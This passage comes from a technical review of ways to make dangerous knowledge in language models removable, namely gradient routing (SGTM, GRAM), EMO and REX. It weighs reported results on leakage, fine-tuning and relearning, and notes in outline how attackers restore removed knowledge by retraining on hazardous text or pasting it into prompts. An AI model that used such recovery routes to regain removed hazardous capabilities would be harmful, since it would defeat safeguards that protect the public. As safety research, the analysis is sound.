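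The loss in neighboring subjects is more serious. SGTM kept much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter, but much less than the weak filter. Still, at any given level of that knowledge, it removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

The standard version of SGTM also fails to produce a good model for authorized users. Even before the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because only a small part of the network had been allowed to learn the subject. In a looser version, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons and let biology text update the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and some shared output weights. This model matched an ordinary one trained with 30% less compute before deletion and 88% less after it, so giving up some isolation made the model much better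 at biology for authorized users while deletion still removed most of that gain.

### How unlabeled text ends up in the right module

Any classifier will miss some hazardous text. Under filtering, the model learns from that text as it would from any other. Under gradient routing, much of the learning goes to the removable module even though nobody labeled the text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose three steps:

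1. The labeled text creates features in the module that are useful for a broader subject.
2. Those features help to predict unlabeled text on the same subject, so the errors on that text are smaller.
3. Smaller errors give the rest of the network less reason to learn the same features.

In the earlier example, labeled text has already raised b to 3. When the model then sees an unlabeled text with the answer 5, it predicts 2 + 3 = 5, so the gradient is zero and a stays at 2. A filtered model has no b, so it predicts 2, gets a gradient of −6, and begins to store the missing knowledge in a. A real module predicts imperfectly, so the general part still learns something from text that the labeling missed, but less than it would without the module.

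Absorption can extend well beyond the labeled text. Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a language model's activity. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This is useful if the labels cover only part of a hazard. But a module for dangerous virology may also absorb some harmless biology, which the developer would then delete with it.

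When some training text is unlabeled, deleting a module removes a capability only if the module also took part in predicting the unlabeled text. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each subject its own expert and runs only one expert per layer on a given text. In the test with forest stories, it sent the unlabeled ones to the general expert, so deleting the forest expert removed nothing unless every forest story had a label.

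Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. They measured how strongly each story would update each part of the model with all masks off. In the reserved parameters, Spanish stories produced much larger updates than English stories did, which supports absorption. In the general parameters, updates were only slightly larger for English. This is less clear evidence, though updates of the same size can teach a model very different things.

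A better measure is leakage, the share of unlabeled forget data that effectively reaches the general part. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Its leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A filtered model has 100% leakage by definition, because it learns normally from everything the filter misses.

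Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. The trend is encouraging because larger models learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. But all four models were tiny, and Spanish is far easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

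### One core and several modules

SGTM removes one subject, while a company may want to control several separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for this purpose. Each feed-forward layer has a large core network, which always runs, and one small module for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

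h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off.

Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label on the text determines which module runs, and afterwards the developer decides which modules to leave on. This avoids much of the uncertainty in working out what each expert does, since the developer knows from the start which module is supposed to hold virology knowledge.

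On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Each training step updates the module, but it updates the shared parameters (the core, the attention layers and the embeddings) only with a probability the developer sets. On general text, each step updates the core, and occasionally a randomly chosen module also runs and is updated.

Occasionally running a module on general text during training keeps the core's performance steady whichever modules are on. In a test on children's stories, a core trained without this did worse whenever a module was switched on. When a module ran on every batch of general text, the core came to rely on having one and did badly alone. Roland and colleagues recommend running modules on some of those batches, but not all.

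### Measuring performance in compute

GRAM's results use a measure called the compute ratio. Let L(s) be the error of an ordinary model on some subject after s training steps. To score another model with error ℓ, Roland and colleagues find the step at which the ordinary model had that same error and divide by the step that matches its final error:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(final error of the ordinary model).

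If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and the other model is only as good as the ordinary model was after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means the other model is better.

No method comes close to the ideal ratio of 0 for a removed subject, because anyone who can read English can predict many of the words in a virology paper. The fair comparison is therefore with a filtered model. The loss of skill at a ratio of 0.6 may also be smaller than it sounds, since error falls only slowly in the later stages of training.

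In the test on children's stories, with 26 million parameters and four removable topics, the average scores were as follows:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

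LoRA adds knowledge to a finished model by training small extra matrices while the original parameters stay fixed. Roland and colleagues first trained a model without the restricted topics, then trained a separate set of matrices, called an adapter, for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the forget data. It removed the least, and relearning undid almost all of that removal. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering on every measure.

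The same stories show how the main setting trades isolation against competence:

| How often the shared parameters learn from restricted text | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting the shared parameters learn from all the training text gives authorized users the best model but makes removal less effective, while keeping restricted text from them entirely makes removal cleaner but the model worse for everyone. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 30% and 50%. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the shared parameters as frozen while the model learns from restricted text, but in the larger experiments they learned from about half of it.

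### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The core data were 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized or private code. Each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The core data included general papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that the models could not get better at virology just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

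Roland and colleagues compared five versions of the model, one with no restricted subjects and four with one restricted subject each. Filtering needed a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produced all five from one run that used the same compute as training an ordinary model. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It also resisted relearning about as well, whereas MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

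LoRA did just as well as GRAM in this test. When the labels are complete, a developer can therefore get removable modules without gradient routing, by filtering the data, training a clean model and adding the restricted subjects afterwards. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues swapped the two designs, using LoRA matrices inside GRAM and small feed-forward modules in the version trained afterwards. The results depended on how the modules were trained and hardly at all on their design.

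The two methods did differ when several modules were on at once. GRAM had never trained with all four modules on, but in that configuration it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. Combining several LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject. Four modules that combine freely give 16 possible versions of the model, so a hospital could have virology without cybersecurity, and a nuclear laboratory could have both nuclear physics and code.

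### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled half as general text, so their core models learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM ran the core and all four modules on unlabeled text and updated them all.

With every module deleted, a GRAM model with 400 million parameters scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The tradeoff was a slightly lower score on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains the low score on restricted subjects, since the modules had learned to recognize their subjects from the labeled half. To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to make the core slightly smaller and each module much smaller than before.

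The missing labels were spread at random, which probably made the test easier than it would have been with labels from a real classifier. A classifier's mistakes tend to cluster in particular kinds of text, such as a chemistry paper with one dangerous paragraph or a discussion in unusual slang. If the labeled data contain nothing similar, the module may never develop the features it needs to absorb such text. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

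### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and 1% as much restricted text. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, whether the method was GRAM, LoRA or filtering.

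They suggest that small models improve at specialist text mostly by learning how language works, which they can also learn from general text. Larger models already know those basics and gain more from the specialist facts themselves, so they lose more when those facts are missing. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and in absolute terms larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A falling ratio does not guarantee that a model's ability to help with an attack, which is what matters for safety, falls too.

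Resistance to relearning also improved with model size, but the test's design explains at least part of this. At every size, the attacker got the same 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, and could train on them repeatedly. That was more than a fifth of the smallest model's training data on a subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. Half a million tokens is perhaps fifty long scientific papers, and someone who wanted to restore virology could easily find more. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover some of the knowledge under a larger attack.

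The 5-billion-parameter model did unusually well on virology, the subject it kept, but probably because of a change in the training code. Like most developers, the team added up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller models, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules, and the team compensated by training GRAM on the restricted text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they stopped the mixing but kept the extra training on restricted text. In a separate run with 200 million parameters, stopping the mixing raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed the score on removed ones. A developer who failed to prevent the mixing would therefore be able to remove virology effectively, but the model would not have learned it properly.

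### What GRAM has not been tested on

All of GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts text. Nobody has tested these models on WMDP questions or asked them to plan an experiment, and models of this size would probably do too badly for the results to be informative. An average error can also hide what a model knows. In the individual sentences that Roland and colleagues examined, deleting a module mostly affected predictions of specialist terms such as "latency" and "fission", as it should, but they chose those sentences as illustrations, so they may not be representative.

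It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the rest of a model's training. Companies train their models further to follow instructions and give helpful answers, often with examples that touch on biology or computer security. If that training updates the core while the virology module is on, the core may come to depend on the module or learn some virology itself. Models trained with GRAM have not gone through this stage, and Anthropic has not used the method in any production model.

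These methods also cannot separate a dangerous capability from the knowledge it consists of. GRAM's virology module contains what the model learns from virology papers beyond its general training, and much of that is useful to doctors. A narrower module would need labels that pick out only the dangerous material, and the core might still infer some of that material from ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could find a better compromise than filtering in such cases, but they accept that some loss of useful knowledge may be unavoidable.

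An attacker can also paste a virology textbook into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable to this, citing a finding by O'Brien and colleagues that filtered models are. A capable enough model might therefore need very little hazardous knowledge of its own to help the attacker.

The three studies of gradient routing also have an author in common, Alex Cloud, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

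### Modules that form without assigned subjects

Gradient routing works only for hazards that someone identifies before training. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead trains a mixture-of-experts model so that its experts form groups on their own. The method relies on most documents covering a single subject. A standard model selects experts for each token independently, so a single document may use most of them. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts, which encourages the same experts to handle a whole subject.

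To choose the pool, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Third token | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
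| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The pool contains experts 1 and 2. The second token would have gone to expert 4 in a standard model but now has to use expert 2. Another document can have a different pool.

This conflicts with the usual loss term that spreads tokens evenly across experts. Balancing the load over only a few documents at a time pushes each document to use many experts. Wang and colleagues balanced it over many more documents, so different documents could use different experts while all the experts were still used. They also varied the size of the expert pool at random, because a model trained with one size worked poorly with any other.

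Their model has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion for each token, and trained on a trillion tokens. With all 128 experts per layer, it scored 42.8% on MMLU, against 42.4% for a standard model with the same design and data. It was one or two points behind on most other tests. The difference appeared when the team kept only the experts most relevant to each subject and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
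|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

EMO needed little more than a quarter of its experts for any one subject. The standard model lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16, which removed most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU. The team needed only a few example questions to find the right experts in EMO. A more elaborate selection method did not solve the standard model's problem, which was probably due to how it had organized its knowledge.

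Small subsets did worse on general tasks. MMLU has an "other" category for questions that fit none of its main subjects. In versions of the models trained on less data, EMO subsets of 32 and 8 experts scored lower on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, although they matched or beat those models on specialized subjects. Wang and colleagues left the category out of their averages because it does not represent one subject. They regard the weakness as a sign that EMO's capabilities are located in particular groups of experts.

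The routing is consistent with this. When the team grouped tokens by the experts they used, the standard model's groups were categories such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's included health, US politics and film reviews. Different kinds of web page also shared far fewer experts in EMO than in the standard model, especially in the later layers.

But these tests keep the experts for a subject and delete the rest, whereas removing a hazard would mean deleting the subject's experts and keeping the rest. Even if 32 experts are enough to answer biology questions, another 32 may also contain a good deal of biology knowledge, so deleting the first group could leave much of the subject in the model. Every token also passes through the attention layers and one shared expert, which may hold some of the knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off biomedical experts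 where there is a risk of misuse, but they have not tried it. EMO's expert groups also follow the subjects of ordinary documents, so its medical experts would probably cover both dangerous virology and everyday health advice.

Some of this structure can still form late in training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model already trained on a trillion tokens and applied the shared pools only during a final 50 billion tokens. Keeping only 32 experts per layer, the model scored 38.8% on MMLU, 3.5 points below its score with all experts. That drop is larger than EMO's 1.4 points but much smaller than the standard model's drop of about 10.

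## Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM are applied during pretraining, so they can't help a developer whose trained model already has hazardous knowledge spread across its parameters. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a method for such models called REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts). REX adds new experts to a trained mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, trains the router to use them for hazardous text, and deletes them from the public version. Authorized users get the version with the added experts.

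Jin and colleagues write that REX "separates hazardous knowledge from general capability at the architectural level". In their tests, it withstood ordinary fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. But their ablations show that much of the hazardous knowledge is also stored outside the added experts, and that fine-tuning the model without those experts partly restores the knowledge.

### Copying the experts that hazardous text uses most

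The first step is to find the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. For each expert i, REX computes

Δᵢ = share of hazardous tokens that expert i processes − share of general tokens that it processes.

Suppose expert 1 processes 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones, while expert 2 processes 20% and 4%. Expert 1 handles more of the hazardous text, but its two rates differ by only 2 points, compared with 16 for expert 2. REX therefore ranks expert 2 higher. A copy of expert 1 would mostly contain machinery used for all text.

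In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router's matrix. It then scales the originals down by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. If the originals stayed at full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous tokens and training would take much longer, but setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general abilities.

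### Training the router and the original experts

The developer then trains the enlarged model on a mixture of hazardous and general text, with the attention layers, embeddings and shared experts frozen. Gradient masks like those in SGTM let hazardous text update only the added experts and general text update only the original ones. Both kinds of text can update the router. On general text, REX also masks the added experts, so the original experts must make predictions without them. Since hazardous text never updates the original experts, they should gradually lose their knowledge of it.

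Two extra loss terms train the router. Let z be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the added experts. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the first term (the "mass loss") is

- 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and
- 1 × max(0, z − 0.02) on general text.

If the added experts get 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it is zero once they get 75%.

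The mass loss limits the total weight but not how often the router picks an added expert, and even an added expert with a tiny weight takes the place of an original one. The second term, the "rank loss", deals with this on general text. It is

30 × max(0, 0.1 − (s − h)),

where s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and h is the highest score among the added ones. If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the penalty is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The term pushes the added experts' scores down until they fall short of selection by at least 0.1. This matters once training is over, because nothing then masks the added experts on general text.

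In four of the six experiments, Jin and colleagues set the added experts' learning rate to zero, so those experts could not absorb knowledge during this training. The four include the paper's main example, biology on Qwen3.5. There the added experts remained copies of the originals with a little random noise, and hazardous text trained only the router. "Relocating" here means only that the copies kept the knowledge while the originals lost some of theirs.

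### From the full model to the public one

After this training, the developer takes four more steps:

1. Excise the added experts and their router rows, but keep a copy of them.
2. Apply the unlearning method RMU to clean up what remains. This changes only the experts in three early layers.
3. Put the added experts back and fine-tune the whole model on ordinary instruction data.
4. Excise the added experts again for the public release.

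The third step should stop the knowledge from returning. The router sends hazard-related tokens to the added experts, so most of what the model relearns from those tokens should end up in those experts and be removed with them.

REX deletes only the experts it added, so the public model ends up with as many experts as the original. On Qwen3.5, each layer goes from 256 experts to 264 and back to 256. Anything the public model has lost was therefore lost through changes to the values of its original parameters, made by the scaling, the further training and the cleanup. In this respect REX is closer to unlearning than the word "excision" suggests. The added experts preserve the knowledge for authorized users, and hazardous text can be routed to them during training.

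### Results with and without the added experts

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They took hazardous text from the document collections published with WMDP and general text from educational web pages. Intern-S2 is closely related to the Qwen model, since InternLM's web page *Intern S2 Preview* describes it as Qwen3.5 with further training on scientific tasks.

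The scores after the cleanup and before fine-tuning were as follows, in percent:

| Model and subject | WMDP: original | WMDP: with added experts | WMDP: without them | MMLU: original | MMLU: with added experts | MMLU: without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
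| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

On Qwen3.5, removing the biology experts lowers the WMDP score by 48.4 points and MMLU by only 2.9. Compared with the original model, the total MMLU loss is 5.2 points, because the earlier steps had already lowered the score by 2.3. The version for authorized users also has that earlier loss. On Intern-S2, this version scored only 61.9% on WMDP biology after the cleanup, although fine-tuning later raised the score to 78.6%.

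Most effects on general tests were small, with one clear exception. Removing the cybersecurity experts from Gemma 4 cut its school mathematics score from 63.1% to 53.6%. The original model had scored 71.4%, and fine-tuning brought the score back up to 69.9%.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the choice of experts mattered, using the Intern-S2 biology model before the cleanup, when it scored 79.4% on WMDP. Deleting eight random original experts from every layer lowered the score to an average of 78.9% over five random draws, while deleting the added experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU stayed at about 82% in both cases.

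This rules out the possibility that removing any eight experts per layer would have had the same effect. But the test is easy to pass, because the added biology experts carried 65% to 76% of the router's weight on hazardous text across the three models, while eight random original experts would carry about 1%. The steady MMLU score is better evidence that the removal was specific. On Intern-S2, the added experts also carried 20% of the weight on general text, yet removing them barely hurt the model, probably because the original experts had been trained to work without them.

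### How much knowledge stays outside the added experts

The ablations separate what excision achieves from what the cleanup achieves. These are the scores on WMDP biology:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Added experts excised, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Same cleanup applied to the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
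| Excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Excision without cleanup leaves scores of 62.9% to 70.2%. It removes about a third of the margin above guessing on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and a sixth on Gemma 4. Most of what the test measures must therefore remain in the original experts, the shared experts, the attention layers or some combination. Cleanup alone lowers the score much more than excision alone on all three models.

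This also affects how to interpret the 48.4-point gap on Qwen3.5. Before the cleanup, the model scored 81.8% with the added experts and 62.9% without them, a gap of 18.9 points. The cleanup widened the gap to 48.4 points without changing the added experts. Jin and colleagues argue that the knowledge must be stored in these experts, since putting them back raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the rest of the model could answer many of the same questions before the cleanup.

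Another explanation is that the added experts let the model bypass the cleanup. RMU changed layers 7 to 9 of Qwen3.5, but not the added experts in those layers. When present, these experts may pass hazardous text on without scrambling it, so that later layers can use knowledge they already had. Putting back only the added experts in layers 7 to 9 could test this. If the score rose most of the way to 80.8%, the added experts in the other layers would contain little that the model lacked.

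The tests of the training method suggest that its extra parts cause forgetting more than they improve separation. With gradient masks alone, Intern-S2 scored 84.2% on WMDP biology with its added experts and 68.4% without them. Masking the added experts on general text and adding the two routing losses lowered these scores to 79.4% and 64.3%, but the gap between them barely changed, from 15.8 points to 15.1. WMDP biology has 1,273 questions (*ICCU*, 2026), so each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and the drops of four to five points are probably real.

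Neither the training nor the cleanup changes the attention layers or embeddings, and nobody has measured how much hazardous knowledge those parts hold in these models. The attempt to make image-and-text models forget people suggests that feed-forward layers store information and attention mostly passes it along. If the same is true here, the leftover knowledge is mainly in the original and shared experts. On Qwen3.5, REX trains the original experts on only 109 million tokens of general text, so a longer run might make them forget more.

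### What survives ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference. They excluded any method that cut the model's score by more than half on at least one of four general tests. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered Qwen3.5's score to 25.0% on WMDP biology, but also to 28.1% on MMLU. Before fine-tuning, REX did about as well as the best of the remaining methods. It had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six cases and was never more than 5 points above the lowest.

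They then fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of instruction data, without the life-science parts. The share of the removal that survives is

(original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning).

For REX on Qwen3.5 biology, this is (83.2 − 42.8) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 / 50.8, or about 80%. For RMU it is (83.2 − 78.3) / (83.2 − 44.1) = 4.9 / 39.1, or about 13%. The full set of results is:

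| Model and subject | REX: WMDP before → after | REX: removal kept | RMU: WMDP before → after | RMU: removal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 → 42.8 | 80% | 44.1 → 78.3 | 13% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 → 55.0 | 53% | 37.4 → 82.0 | 3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 → 41.3 | 83% | 29.2 → 60.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 → 27.3 | 103% | 27.5 → 40.6 | 56% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 → 29.8 | 89% | 35.7 → 51.2 | 33% |
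| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 → 34.0 | 79% | 26.8 → 35.7 | 63% |

The share of the reduction that remains after fine-tuning can make a method look better than it is if the method removed little to begin with. NPO, which trains a model to treat hazardous passages as bad answers, lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the score was still 76.0% after fine-tuning. REX does well on both the initial reduction and the share kept. It had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six cases, by at least 19.5 points in biology. On Gemma 4 cybersecurity, its lead over the next best method was only 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce.

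The result for biology on Intern-S2 is much weaker. At 55.0%, the public model has recovered about half of the original model's margin above guessing. This may be because Intern-S2 was trained on more science, which might have spread biology over more of the network. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on the model series, describes a collection of scientific documents focused on life sciences, chemistry and materials science. But the REX settings also differed, since the added experts learned from hazardous text on Intern-S2 and stayed fixed on Qwen3.5, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

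### Fine-tuning without the added experts

These results depend on having the added experts in place during fine-tuning. People who download the public model don't have them. Jin and colleagues tested something close to this situation by fine-tuning the cleaned model without putting the added experts back:

| WMDP biology | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excised and cleaned, before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
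| Fine-tuned with the added experts, then excised | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned without the added experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Original model with the same cleanup, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Without the added experts, only 40% of the removal remains on Qwen3.5, 35% on Intern-S2 and 51% on Gemma 4. REX still outperforms the same cleanup applied to the original model by about 16 points. So the earlier training and excision make a lasting difference, but it is much smaller than the headline figures.

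On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores of 63.0% and 64.6% are almost the same as before any cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU cleanup and little else. This fits the evidence that RMU suppresses knowledge without removing it. It also means much of the public model's low score comes from RMU, the less durable of the two steps. Gemma 4 kept more of the cleanup's effect. The cleanup held up better for cybersecurity on all three models, with scores just under 36% after fine-tuning without the added experts, compared with 43% to 48% before the cleanup.

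According to Jin and colleagues, keeping the added experts in place helps because the router sends hazard-related tokens to them, so the resulting updates go to those experts too. That may be part of the reason, although the fine-tuning data can't have contained many such tokens. The added experts may also make fine-tuning less likely to undo the cleanup. Scrambled signals could make a model worse at some harmless text, and fine-tuning would then correct those signals. If the added experts already process that text well, fine-tuning has less error to correct.

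*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, describes REX on a fourth model, with one set of 16 added experts per layer for both subjects. When the team fine-tuned this model with the added experts in place, the biology score rose from 36.2% to 40.8%, which preserved 90% of the removal. Fine-tuning without them raised the score to 64.0%, which preserved only 40%. After a further round of safety training with the added experts in place, the public version scored 43.7% on biology and 33.2% on cybersecurity. A developer that keeps the added experts for later training can therefore update its model repeatedly without much of the knowledge returning, at least over these two rounds.

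The effect of fine-tuning after publication is less clear, because none of the fine-tuning runs that Jin and colleagues describe starts from the finished public model, which scores 42.8% on Qwen3.5. That model has already been fine-tuned once, so it might rebound less than the cleaned model did, but it still contains the same leftover knowledge.

### Harder tests of removal

Fine-tuning on data that excludes the life sciences shows whether old knowledge resurfaces, but it is a poor guide to what someone determined to recover that knowledge could do. That person would train on biology. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a relearning test on hazardous text.

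Other unlearning methods have done badly on such tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) applied several well-known unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the resulting models on 1,020 WMDP biology questions and tested them on another 255. None of the methods prevented recovery when the learning rate was tuned enough. Training on questions from the same benchmark is a severe attack because it also teaches the format, but anyone can do it with a published model.

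Data filtering has passed a more demanding test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, then attacked them with up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The attack used about as many tokens as the fine-tuning in the REX experiments, but all of its tokens were on the hazardous subject. REX would probably resist for fewer steps, because its public model keeps most of a network that had learned the subject, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

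The WMDP score is another weak point. O'Brien and colleagues found that models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, so they prepared a subset of WMDP biology that makes this harder and a fill-in-the-blank version. Shortcuts could raise a model's score above what its knowledge alone would produce, in which case REX has removed more than the figures show. But the cleanup could also prevent a model from choosing the right option while leaving knowledge that it could still use in a longer answer. Jin and colleagues report no test in which the public model has to explain or plan anything hazardous.

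### What else leaves with the experts

The losses on MMLU are concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazard. After biology removal, the biology and health subjects account for 57% to 75% of the fall in the score, with only 15% of the questions. The scores were:

| Model | Biology and health: original | Biology and health: public model | Same, after fine-tuning | Other subjects: original | Other subjects: public model |
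|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 79.0% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 70.3% |

Losing 20 points in medicine and biology is serious for anyone who wants to use the public model in those fields, and fine-tuning restores less than half of the loss. On Intern-S2, the same cleanup without REX did much less damage, leaving biology and health at 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that cleanup alone only suppresses answers to the test, while excision also removes the surrounding knowledge. That may explain why REX lasts longer, but it also means that REX removes general knowledge of a field, not only the hazardous part. RMU can be just as indiscriminate on other models. On Gemma 4, the separately tuned RMU baseline lowered biology and health to 60.4%.

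The way REX chooses experts probably contributes to the loss. It selects experts that the model uses more for hazardous biology than for educational web pages, and an expert for ordinary biology would also qualify. Comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology might produce a narrower set, if the model has any experts specific to hazardous biology.

Cybersecurity removal had a similar effect on MMLU's four computer science subjects. Before fine-tuning, the public models' scores on these subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5% for Qwen3.5, from 87.4% to 72.1% for Intern-S2 and from 69.7% to 47.3% for Gemma 4. The subjects make up only 3% of MMLU, so these drops barely change the overall score.

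Very low WMDP cybersecurity scores may be another sign that a method removed too much knowledge. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled WMDP cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that kept its usual accuracy on those questions and guessed on the rest would score about 30%. After REX, Qwen3.5 scored 28.2% and Intern-S2 scored 26.3%, so both had probably lost some harmless security knowledge too.
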